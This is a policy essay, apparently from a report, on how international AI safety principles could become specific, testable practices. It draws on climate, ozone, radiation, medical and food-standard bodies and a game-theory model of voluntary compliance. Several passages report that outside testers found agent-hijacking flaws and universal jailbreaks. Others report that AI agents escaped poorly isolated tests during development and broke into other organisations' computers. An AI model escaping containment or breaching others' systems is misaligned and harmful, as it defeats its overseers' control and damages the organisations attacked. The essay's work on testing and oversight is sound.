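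The task force calls all this "good practice" and cannot oblige anyone to follow it. The obligation comes from the climate treaties. At Katowice in 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement decided that every country must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. They also let developing countries with limited capacity use a threshold of 85 per cent instead of 95, and arranged for outside experts to review the results.

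The tiers made the guidelines much easier to use. A small ministry can start with a spreadsheet and a table of default values, so it cannot easily claim that the task is beyond it, while a rich country has no excuse for using only the defaults for its largest sources.

The system has been slow, however. Governments did not require rich countries to use the 2006 guidelines until 2015. A country can also follow the method correctly and get the wrong answer. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined measurements from American oil and gas sites and estimated that methane emissions were about 60 per cent higher than in the official inventory, probably because the standard factors missed large leaks from faulty equipment. An AI testing method could fail in the same way if every developer ran the same approved tests and those tests missed the dangerous behaviour.

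### Engineers on the ozone panel

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1990 a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has advised them on whether industry can manage without these chemicals, with committees for uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Many members are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals.

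Governments usually start the work by putting a question in a formal decision. A committee then examines possible substitutes for a chemical, including how well they perform, what they cost and how soon factories could switch, and reports which are technically and economically feasible. Governments use the answer to negotiate the timetable, and national laws then bind the companies. The committee's engineers can say that a substitute would be ready in four years without recommending a ban on the old chemical.

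This worked well for CFC-113, a solvent that electronics firms used to clean circuit boards. Many users doubted they could do without it. Engineers from firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had been trying alternatives in their own plants, including ways of soldering that left so little residue that the boards needed no cleaning. They could tell the committee how these alternatives had performed on a production line. In 1992, governments brought forward the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996.

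Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thought that the mixture of members kept the advice honest. If an engineer exaggerated the difficulty of a change, a competitor who had already made it could contradict the claim. Companies had a reason to send good people because they came home knowing which substitutes worked.

The phase-out of methyl bromide went less well. Farmers used it to sterilise soil, and rich countries were due to stop by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no feasible substitute. Governments had not defined how much extra cost would make a substitute economically infeasible. The United States asked for so many exemptions that governments held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they allowed it to use more than a third of its 1991 consumption in 2005. Some Californian strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2016. Many refrigerator and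 air-conditioner makers had also replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments did not agree to reduce hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

A similar committee for AI could ask engineers from rival laboratories how long an outside test takes, how much it costs and what access the testers need. Governments would benefit from defining "feasible" before companies start applying for exemptions.

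### Four steps in radiation protection

Radiation protection divides the work into more steps. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955, assesses how much radiation people receive and what it does to them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how to protect people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns the recommendations into safety standards, and states write the laws.

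The division matters most where the evidence runs out. UNSCEAR's scientists have long found the evidence on doses below about 100 millisieverts too uncertain to settle how the cancer risk behaves. An employer still needs a limit. ICRP therefore recommends assuming that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, by roughly 4 per cent per sievert for adult workers. Its recommended limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. A worker who received exactly that in a year would take on an extra risk of about

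0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000.

Whether that is acceptable is a judgement about values, and ICRP makes it openly, so that UNSCEAR doesn't have to.

The IAEA's standards are usable largely because they assign each duty to a particular party, such as the government, the regulator or the organisation that holds the licence. A hospital's managers can look up their obligations and check compliance using badges that record each worker's radiation dose.

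Findings about radiation move slowly into law, as the dose limit for the lens of the eye shows. In April 2011, after studies had linked cataracts to lower doses than experts had expected, ICRP cut its recommended limit from 150 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. IAEA adopted the new figure, and the European Union gave its members until February 2018 to put it into law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped work on a similar change in 2016. Several generations of AI models would have become obsolete before the first of those laws took effect.

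Vague guidance caused a different failure after the Fukushima accident. For people living on contaminated land, ICRP recommends choosing a reference level between 1 and 20 millisieverts a year. In April 2011, Japan's government used 20 for school grounds. Parents were furious, and Toshiso Kosako, a radiation expert advising the prime minister, resigned in protest. A month later, the education ministry announced that it would aim for 1 millisievert at schools. Both figures were within ICRP's range. ICRP had left the hardest choice to officials during an emergency, without separate advice for children in schools.

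ICRP is a private charity that chooses its own members. No treaty gives it authority, and its recommendations matter because the IAEA and national regulators keep using them. The body that recommends AI practices could also be outside the UN, provided that regulators, standards bodies and companies came to rely on its work.

### From certainty to a recommendation in medicine

Doctors have a more explicit way to turn evidence into advice. GRADE is a method for rating medical evidence and deciding how strongly to recommend a treatment. An international group of researchers began developing it in 2000, and the World Health Organization (WHO) and many medical societies use it.

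A guideline group starts by specifying the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with and the outcomes that matter most. Reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with one another, involve patients unlike those in the question, leave a wide margin of error or seem to have been published selectively. They can raise the rating for observational studies if, for example, the effect is very large. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes that the group considers critical.

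The group then decides what to recommend by weighing the benefits against the harms and considering what patients value, what the treatment costs and whether hospitals can provide it. A *strong* recommendation ("we recommend") means that almost all informed patients would want the treatment, so a health service can reasonably make it standard practice. A *conditional* one ("we suggest") means that sensible people would make different choices, so the doctor should discuss it with the patient.

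In September 2020 WHO applied this to corticosteroids for Covid-19. Among critically ill patients, the drugs prevented an estimated 87 deaths per 1,000, with moderate certainty, and WHO strongly recommended them for severe and critical illness. For patients with mild illness, the best estimate was 39 extra deaths per 1,000, with low certainty, and WHO conditionally recommended against the drugs. A principle such as "treat Covid-19 patients appropriately" would not have helped clinicians decide which patients should get them.

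GRADE doesn't stop people from overstating their case. Paul Alexander and colleagues (2014) examined 456 recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. WHO had labelled 289 of them strong, and more than half of those relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE's developers accept strong recommendations based on such evidence in a few situations, for instance when a treatment might save someone from a life-threatening illness and has tolerable side effects. Usually, though, labelling a recommendation strong when the evidence is weak presents an open question to doctors as settled.

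Within WHO, one team reviews the studies, and a separate group of clinicians, patients and other experts votes on or negotiates the recommendation. If governments wanted one organisation to produce both the UN Panel's findings and the resulting practices, they could likewise give the two jobs to separate groups.

### A draft practice: independent testing before release

The text below is an illustration that no panel, government or company has issued. Its numbers are placeholders that a real guideline group would have to justify.

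The evidence that outside testers find flaws is fairly direct. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick known as agent hijacking, the weaknesses let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one working day. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to drop its safeguards, for every system they had tested. In both cases the developers had already tested the models themselves.

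The reviewer's independence probably matters, as well as the second look itself. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories and paid them from a common fund, while other factories continued to hire their own. The independent auditors reported pollution much more accurately, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. This is only indirect support, because a factory's pollution is easier to measure than a language model's safety.

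On GRADE's scale, one could give moderate certainty to the claim that outside testers find serious flaws that developers miss. A higher rating is harder to justify because the testers and developers chose which cases to publish. The claim that fixing these flaws reduces harm after release has low certainty, because nobody has compared similar models with and without outside testing. The overall rating is low because harm is the outcome that matters most.

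That would normally lead to a conditional recommendation. For the most capable models, there is a case for a strong one, because a few weeks' delay is a small drawback compared with harm that could be very large. A developer could reasonably object that there are too few qualified testers, that every outsider with access is a security risk, and that the public may take a completed test as proof of safety. The group would have to answer those objections before calling the recommendation strong.

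Deployers need different wording because they face different failures. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thai clinics use an AI system that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The system had performed very well in the laboratory, but in the clinics, where the lighting was often poor, it rejected 21 per cent of the images as unfit to read. Language can cause worse errors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A test at the developer's offices in California would probably have caught neither problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators more generally to fit their tests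 to the setting, the use and the audience.

| | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | Models that could substantially help with a serious cyberattack or biological weapon, or work unsupervised for many hours | Systems that affect someone's health, liberty, job or money |
| Conditional recommendation | Other general-purpose models | Other uses, such as drafting advertisements |
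| Wording | Before release, give evaluators who do not depend on you at least 20 working days with the version you plan to release, with its safeguards on and off. Fix every serious flaw they report, or explain in writing why you are releasing the model anyway. | Before use, get the evaluators' summary for the version you are buying. Ask someone outside the project to test the whole system on at least 300 cases from your own work, in your users' languages. Set the pass mark first. Repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. |
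| Exceptions | You may release an urgent security fix first if outside testing follows within 10 working days. This does not apply to models that anyone can download, because you cannot recall them. | A small organisation may use a test that its professional or trade body ran for many members, and add 30 cases of its own. |
| Check | A public record, dated before release, names the evaluators, the model version, their access, the number of runs and any serious flaws still open. The evaluators confirm that it is accurate. | An auditor picks several systems from the organisation's list and looks for a test record for each, dated before first use and naming the version in use. |

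Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort letters from family doctors by urgency. It runs 300 old letters through the system and finds no serious mistakes. If the letters are a fair sample, the rule for clean runs (3 ÷ n) lets the hospital be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 per cent. At 50,000 letters a year, that could still mean up to about 500 serious mistakes. The test would justify little more than a supervised trial in which staff continue to read the letters.

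The check would show an outsider that a test took place and who ran it, but not that the test was good, so the record needs enough detail for other experts to judge its quality. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly asks evaluators to report enough for readers to understand their results and decide how much to trust them.

Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent last summer's incident at OpenAI, because those agents broke out during the company's own training and evaluations. A guideline group would need to write a separate practice for containing models during development.

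### What a principle leaves out

The Paris Call contains a much looser version of this practice. In the text on Government.nl, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". A developer could give a government institute six weeks with a model and full access to its safeguards, or give a consultant two days with the public version, and say in either case that it had kept its promise. An outsider would struggle to disprove this.

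Vague guidance also hurts customers. A hospital's lawyer can do little with the word "appropriate" in a purchasing contract, but she can ask for the evaluators' summary and a version number. Prime Minister Mia Mottley made an equally concrete request at the Barbados summit in November. She wanted every purchase to give the buyer the right to switch the system off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The corresponding principle, "Keep humans in control", is vague enough that few sellers would refuse to sign it.

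Vague wording also makes it hard to learn whether testing works. If every company decides for itself what counts as testing, researchers cannot compare those that tested with those that didn't, and the low certainty rating above will not improve. The UN Panel's members found more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, few of which include a way to measure whether they work. Some include no measurement, and others record only inputs. The members plan a thematic brief on these instruments and how to evaluate them, which could supply some of the evidence a guideline group would need.

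Countries and companies that disagree about details can still sign the same principles, and principles stay valid when the technology changes. A rule that named a particular test in 2024 might be useless now. That risk is a reason to give each practice a review date, as medical guideline groups often do, rather than rely on principles alone. The principle can be kept beside the practice to explain its purpose. A developer that finds a better way to achieve that purpose can then show its evidence and ask the group to change the wording.

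### Where the current proposals fit

Radiation protection is the fullest of the older arrangements, so it gives the clearest idea of what AI has and lacks.

| Step | Radiation | AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | UNSCEAR | UN Panel and Safety Report |
| Recommend what to do | ICRP | No standing international body; proposals for a baseline and a framework |
| Write detailed standards and methods | IAEA | Standards bodies, and a network of government testing institutes |
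| Make them binding | States | The EU and some other governments, each in its own way |

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, want the UN to fill part of the gap. They led the safety discussions at the first Global Dialogue in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they call for a "common reference baseline for safety", which the UN would assemble from existing texts, including technical standards, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Each country could then see what it already has and what to add.

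Assembling a baseline from existing texts would be quicker than starting again, and governments have already accepted most of them. But the baseline would have the same weaknesses as its sources. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts contain little guidance for deployers, and much of the rest consists of principles. The editors would have to rewrite the useful parts as practices, and somebody would have to check each one against the evidence, since a measure can appear in five codes without anyone having tested it. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay are fairly specific about one practice. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

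They also want a formal channel from the Panel to the Dialogue before the next meeting in May 2027, because they think one is missing. Under the resolution, the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which has time set aside for this. But when the General Assembly told the Dialogue's next co-chairs to negotiate "common understandings" among governments, it asked them to take account of earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, and did not specifically mention the Panel's findings. Diplomats can therefore hear the report and then negotiate without considering it.

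The ozone treaty suggests a simple design for the channel. Governments at the Dialogue could ask the Panel a written question, such as which arrangements for testing before release have found the most serious flaws, and at what cost. The Panel would answer in a thematic brief, which governments would have to discuss at the next session. This would fit the existing mandate because the Panel would still report only evidence. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a closer partnership, in which the Panel and regulators would jointly develop a common testing framework with risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. That would probably produce usable text sooner, but the Panel's members would be helping to write requirements, which is hard to reconcile with being "non-prescriptive".

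The Bridgetown call is broader and less settled. Guterres wants a risk-management framework within a year. He told reporters in Barbados that it would be "a common foundation for AI safety", according to dpa-AFX. WAM (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to have more capacity to test AI in local conditions. Gill told Goldberg that the framework should help countries decide which risks to prioritize and how to handle those that remain, perhaps through insurance.

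Deciding what to put first is the kind of judgement ICRP makes, and Guterres's call does not specify who would make it. Berliner Zeitung described the summit's closing statement as a political appeal with no firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. If governments start talks, they could save time by first agreeing on who will draft the practices and how the drafters will grade the evidence. Otherwise they may spend the year negotiating another set of principles.

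Test methods are further along. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its government institutes began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they adopted the new name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, and presented it as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

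The institutes learn partly by running the same tests. In one joint exercise, they checked how well models followed safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes another exercise, in which they tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. When two institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out whether the difference comes from the model or from the way they tested it.

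The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, scores the answers without a person judging each one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance is for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. These groups would carry out the draft practice above.

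The network's position therefore resembles that of the IPCC's inventory task force before any treaty required its methods. It can recommend how to test a model but cannot decide which models need testing. It could borrow tiers from the inventory guidelines. A small hospital would use a ready-made set of tests, a large one would use tests adapted to local languages and records, and the developer of a frontier model would do specialist work with full access to the model. China is not a member, so its developers would follow methods that their government had no part in writing.

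## Why companies adopt guidance they are free to ignore

A developer that gave outside testers 20 working days with each new model would delay each release by about a month, during which a rival could be selling its own model. Even managers who believe the tests prevent harm might hesitate if they expected the rival to skip them. A simple game with two companies shows when that worry would lead managers to skip the tests and what could remove it.

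### A game with two developers

Each company decides whether to follow a recommended practice without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are in invented units of profit, with company A's listed first in each cell.

| | B follows | B does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A follows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A does not follow | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both follow, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry more. A company that follows alone pays for the tests, loses sales and ends up with nothing. Suppose A thinks B will follow with probability p. On average, A gets 4p if it follows and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it doesn't. Following pays if

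4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

If each company puts the chance that the other will follow the practice at 60 per cent, both skip it, although both would prefer that they both follow it. At 70 per cent, both follow it. Trusted guidance can therefore change conduct without any penalty, by making each company more confident about what the other will do. The Seoul commitments did this by setting a single date by which every signatory had to publish a safety framework, so each could see whether its rivals had done so.

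Now suppose that a company gets 5 instead of 3 when it alone skips the practice, because the extra month wins customers who stay for years. Skipping then brings 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p on average, which is always more than 4p. Even a company certain that its rival will follow the guidance does better by skipping. Guidance alone therefore fails, and both companies skip the practice and get 2. Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

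Companies have more reason to follow the practice if the second game is repeated. Developers release models again and again, so a company can respond to a rival's breach by abandoning the practice itself. The rival would then get 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 every round. A breach doesn't pay if the company considering it values the next round's profit at a third or more of this round's. But the other company has to notice the breach, which is hard if the practice is vague. The prospect of lower profits later may also not deter a developer that believes one big lead in AI would end the competition for good.

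The other remedy is a reward for following. If every company that follows receives an extra r, following brings 4p + r on average and is the better choice when p > 2 − r. A reward below 1 changes nothing. A reward between 1 and 2 restores the first kind of game. With a reward of 1.5, for example, each company follows if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. With a reward above 2, following is the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of the same size for skipping the practice would work equally well.

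Some executives talk as if they are in the second game. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial expert analysis, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. A company could have good reason to say this because it is willing to test its models if everyone has to, or because it is large and expects the rules to burden smaller competitors more. The speech alone cannot show which motive was stronger.

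### Where the reward could come from

A large customer can make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business. In 2008, Walmart told the makers of its own-brand food to get certified under standards recognised by the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body. No law required this, but a supplier that refused could lose Walmart as a customer. A group of hospitals could similarly refuse to buy any AI system that comes without a summary from independent evaluators.

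Governments are large customers too. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against cyberattack, such as prompt security updates. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate to bid for some government contracts involving sensitive or personal information.

Under the same scheme, a small British organisation that certifies all its operations can get £25,000 of cyber cover at no extra charge. Insurers can afford such offers only if the required practices prevent enough claims. If a practice cuts a hospital's yearly chance of a five-million-euro claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the insurer saves 50,000 euros a year on average, so the discount can be no larger than that. Insurers have little claims history for AI from which to estimate such savings. One American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has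 nevertheless begun to link cover for AI agents to audits against a standard it developed.

**Liability** law can reward a company for having followed voluntary guidance if something later goes wrong. An Ohio law of 2018 gives businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence if customers sue them over a data breach, but it does not require any business to adopt one. The governments behind the Paris Call have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and ABC Color reported that they want to give companies legal certainty as well as protect victims. They could do both by offering a similar defence to developers that can prove they followed a recognised practice.

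Investors helped create a safety standard for mining. In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds led investors in asking more than 700 companies to disclose details of their dams. The two bodies then joined the UN Environment Programme and the industry's main international association in convening experts to write a voluntary standard, which appeared in 2020. The association's members promised to meet it at their most dangerous dams within three years.

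Skilled staff are hard to replace, which gives them some influence. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. More recently, a hundred OpenAI employees urged their chief executive to resist demands from the US Department of Defense, according to *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a newsletter from the French AI safety group CeSIA.

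The dispute also fuelled a boycott of ChatGPT. The boycott of Nestlé over baby milk is better evidence that a threat to a company's reputation can lead it to adopt a code. Campaigners began that boycott in 1977 over how Nestlé marketed formula in poor countries. In 1981, the World Health Organization's member states adopted a voluntary marketing code, so the campaigners could demand that Nestlé follow a specific text. Nestlé agreed to follow it in 1984, and the campaigners suspended the boycott. They resumed it four years later, saying that Nestlé had not kept its word.

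Governments can also make restraint harder. The Defense Department's quarrel was mainly with Anthropic, which had refused to lift certain limits on the military use of its models. CeSIA quotes a New York Times columnist who called the response the worst punitive action against a large American company in decades. The Trump administration also blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. While the block lasted, a developer that wanted to follow the most obvious practice for independent testing had to defy its own government or find other testers.

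### How food standards gained legal weight

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) is a good example of a scientific panel whose voluntary advice gained legal force. It first met in 1956 and advises two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its independent scientists estimate how much of a substance a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They usually find the highest dose that has no effect on laboratory animals and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100.

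Zeranol, a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster, shows how this works. In monkeys, JECFA's experts found no hormonal effect at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, so they set the acceptable intake for people at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 30 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult. They also recommended limits for the residues left in meat, at 2 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and 10 per kilogram of liver. Somebody who ate 300 grams of beef and 100 grams of liver every day, both at the limit, would consume

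0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6 micrograms,

or about a twentieth of the acceptable amount.

JECFA only advises. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments that the same two agencies founded in the early 1960s, decides whether to adopt the limits as international standards. For three decades, governments could ignore a Codex standard without legal consequences, and many did.

Codex food safety standards are still voluntary in name, but ignoring them can be expensive for a country since 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work and its agreement on sanitary measures came into force. The agreement names Codex as the source of international food safety standards, and the WTO presumes that import rules are lawful if they conform to a Codex standard. A country may set stricter rules, but it needs a scientific justification, usually a risk assessment, and exporting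 countries can challenge it. If it loses and keeps the rule, they can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate with tariffs.

The European Community banned growth hormones in cattle during the 1980s and stopped importing hormone-treated beef in 1989. American beef exporters lost sales, but the United States had little chance of a binding ruling under the old trade rules. In 1991, Codex members voted down residue limits for the hormones. They voted again by secret ballot in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, and adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

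The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the next year. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in January 1998 that the Community did not have to copy Codex standards and could choose a higher level of protection. The Community lost because it had not produced a risk assessment that supported the ban, but it kept the ban anyway. In 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and American officials imposed 100 per cent tariffs on goods including Roquefort cheese. The two sides reached a compromise only in 2009, when Europe kept its ban but agreed to let in more hormone-free beef without duty.

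The standards had made it more expensive for Europe to ignore JECFA's advice, but not enough to change its policy. Voters there strongly opposed hormones in beef, and politicians preferred to let cheesemakers bear the cost.

The change also affected Codex, whose committees had mostly been places where food scientists and officials settled technical details. Once a standard could decide a trade dispute, governments had reason to fight over the draft. Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen (2005) found that members increasingly brought the positions and conflicts of the WTO into Codex. In 2012, members adopted limits for ractopamine, another drug that promotes growth in livestock, by 69 votes to 67, although JECFA had assessed it years earlier. A government that loses such a vote has little reason to treat the result as a shared scientific judgement.

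There were gains too, as governments that had taken little interest in Codex began to take part and the two UN agencies set up a fund in 2003 to help poorer countries do so. JECFA was partly shielded because the votes took place elsewhere, although the Community attacked some of the evidence behind JECFA's findings as old. For AI, this is another argument for keeping the scientists apart from the people who write the practices. The Codex experience also suggests that the UN Panel should settle its rules on disagreements and conflicts of interest before its findings gain legal weight, because governments and companies will fight harder over them afterwards.

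### How AI guidance can gain force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the Codex arrangement, because it gives signatories a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. One of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most powerful models. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies and can expect more questions from the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act, and it can take a signatory's commitments into account when setting the amount.

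Most leading Western developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, found the reward large enough to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet its duties under the Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, and how they use outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

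If a developer wrote a practice set out by an international body into its framework, California's attorney general could hold the company to it without a new statute. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A million-dollar penalty is also small for the largest AI companies, so the law probably works as much through publicity as through the penalty.

Texas instead offers protection through its AI law, in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or with another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. The defence is useful to deployers as well as developers, because the law covers both. A court would have to decide whether a UN-backed set of practices counts as recognised.

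The Paris Call could also lead companies to adopt voluntary guidance. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. If a French or Canadian authority recognised a set of practices, the companies that signed would already have promised to follow it. They would face a fine for breaking that promise only if national law provided for one.

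In a video message to the Barbados summit in November, President Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles before they get access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then. The list had grown quickly, and Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) counted twelve states on the Élysée's list as early as 10 November, twice as many as the first reports gave.

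In the two-company game, losing access to a large market would easily be a penalty of more than 2. But Macron's condition, as reported, requires companies to agree with principles, so a company could sign, keep its access and carry on as before. The condition would do more good if access depended on evidence that a company had carried out a practice, such as a public record of independent tests before release.

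Trade law would complicate the plan. Under a WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to base their product rules on relevant international standards, which could help a country defend a requirement drawn from a respected global text. But the agreement covers goods, while companies sell most AI as an online service, and it names no equivalent of Codex. The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

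Europe depends on American models as well. In June, Anthropic took its newest models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to KSAT. If France threatened to exclude American developers that refused to sign, the US government could threaten to withhold the models that French companies want to buy.

A voluntary text can also help shape a later law. The day before a group of developers was due to adopt a charter on protecting children, Macron said they would accept the principle of audit and certification before their models reach young users. He also said France would push for European regulation. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that the charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic were to join, is meant to inform French and European legislators. Companies that expect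 such a law have reason to join early because they can influence the draft and avoid changing their systems twice.

There is some evidence that the prospect of a law can lead companies to change their behaviour voluntarily. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that toxic emissions from American factories fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They attributed the difference to a stronger threat of regulation in those states, though pressure from neighbours and customers could explain part of the difference.

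### Whether voluntary measures are enough

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, said in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. They were responding to a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into other organisations' computers. In September, six companies had signed the White House accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

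According to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), scientists want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. Developers would have to report containment failures and, at first, keep such models off external networks. The scientists' letter has no legal force and leaves the design of the body to talks with governments and experts.

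Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. Her claim is reasonable for models on sale in Europe. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and her claim is less convincing for a model that an American company is still testing and has not offered to European customers.

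LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their letter as describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's diagnosis doesn't settle whether the precautions should be compulsory, because a company can neglect ordinary engineering for commercial reasons too. But it does suggest that a guideline group could write useful practices now, without waiting for researchers to agree on how dangerous AI might become.

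Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, said that basic measures such as isolating the test environment and limiting the systems' permissions could have prevented some of the breaches. He compared the proposed registry to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry can learn. He added that countries could share such reports without adopting a single system of regulation.

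The French group CeSIA similarly complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that the declaration set no shared limits on risk. Before the Call, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had predicted that companies would abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. The group wants an AI counterpart to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, with common red lines and inspections to check that companies respect them.

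The comparison with the IAEA supports CeSIA's case less than it seems to. The agency's safety standards bind most countries only if national law adopts them. Its best-known inspections, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, depend on separate agreements that those states have accepted. An AI agency would need similar consent from the United States and China, and neither has signed even the voluntary Paris text.

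Other critics focused on what would happen after the signing. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content of the Call but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Technomedia added that the signatories still had to define how much access independent experts would get. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the Call could be without more signatories, especially the United States and China.

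Those criticisms are fair, but governments are not close to agreeing on binding international rules. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for enforceable red lines to be in operation by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not agreed on any. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* correctly predicted that American opposition would be the main obstacle. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration objects both to "burdensome regulations" and to vague codes of conduct, and precise practices would address only the second objection.

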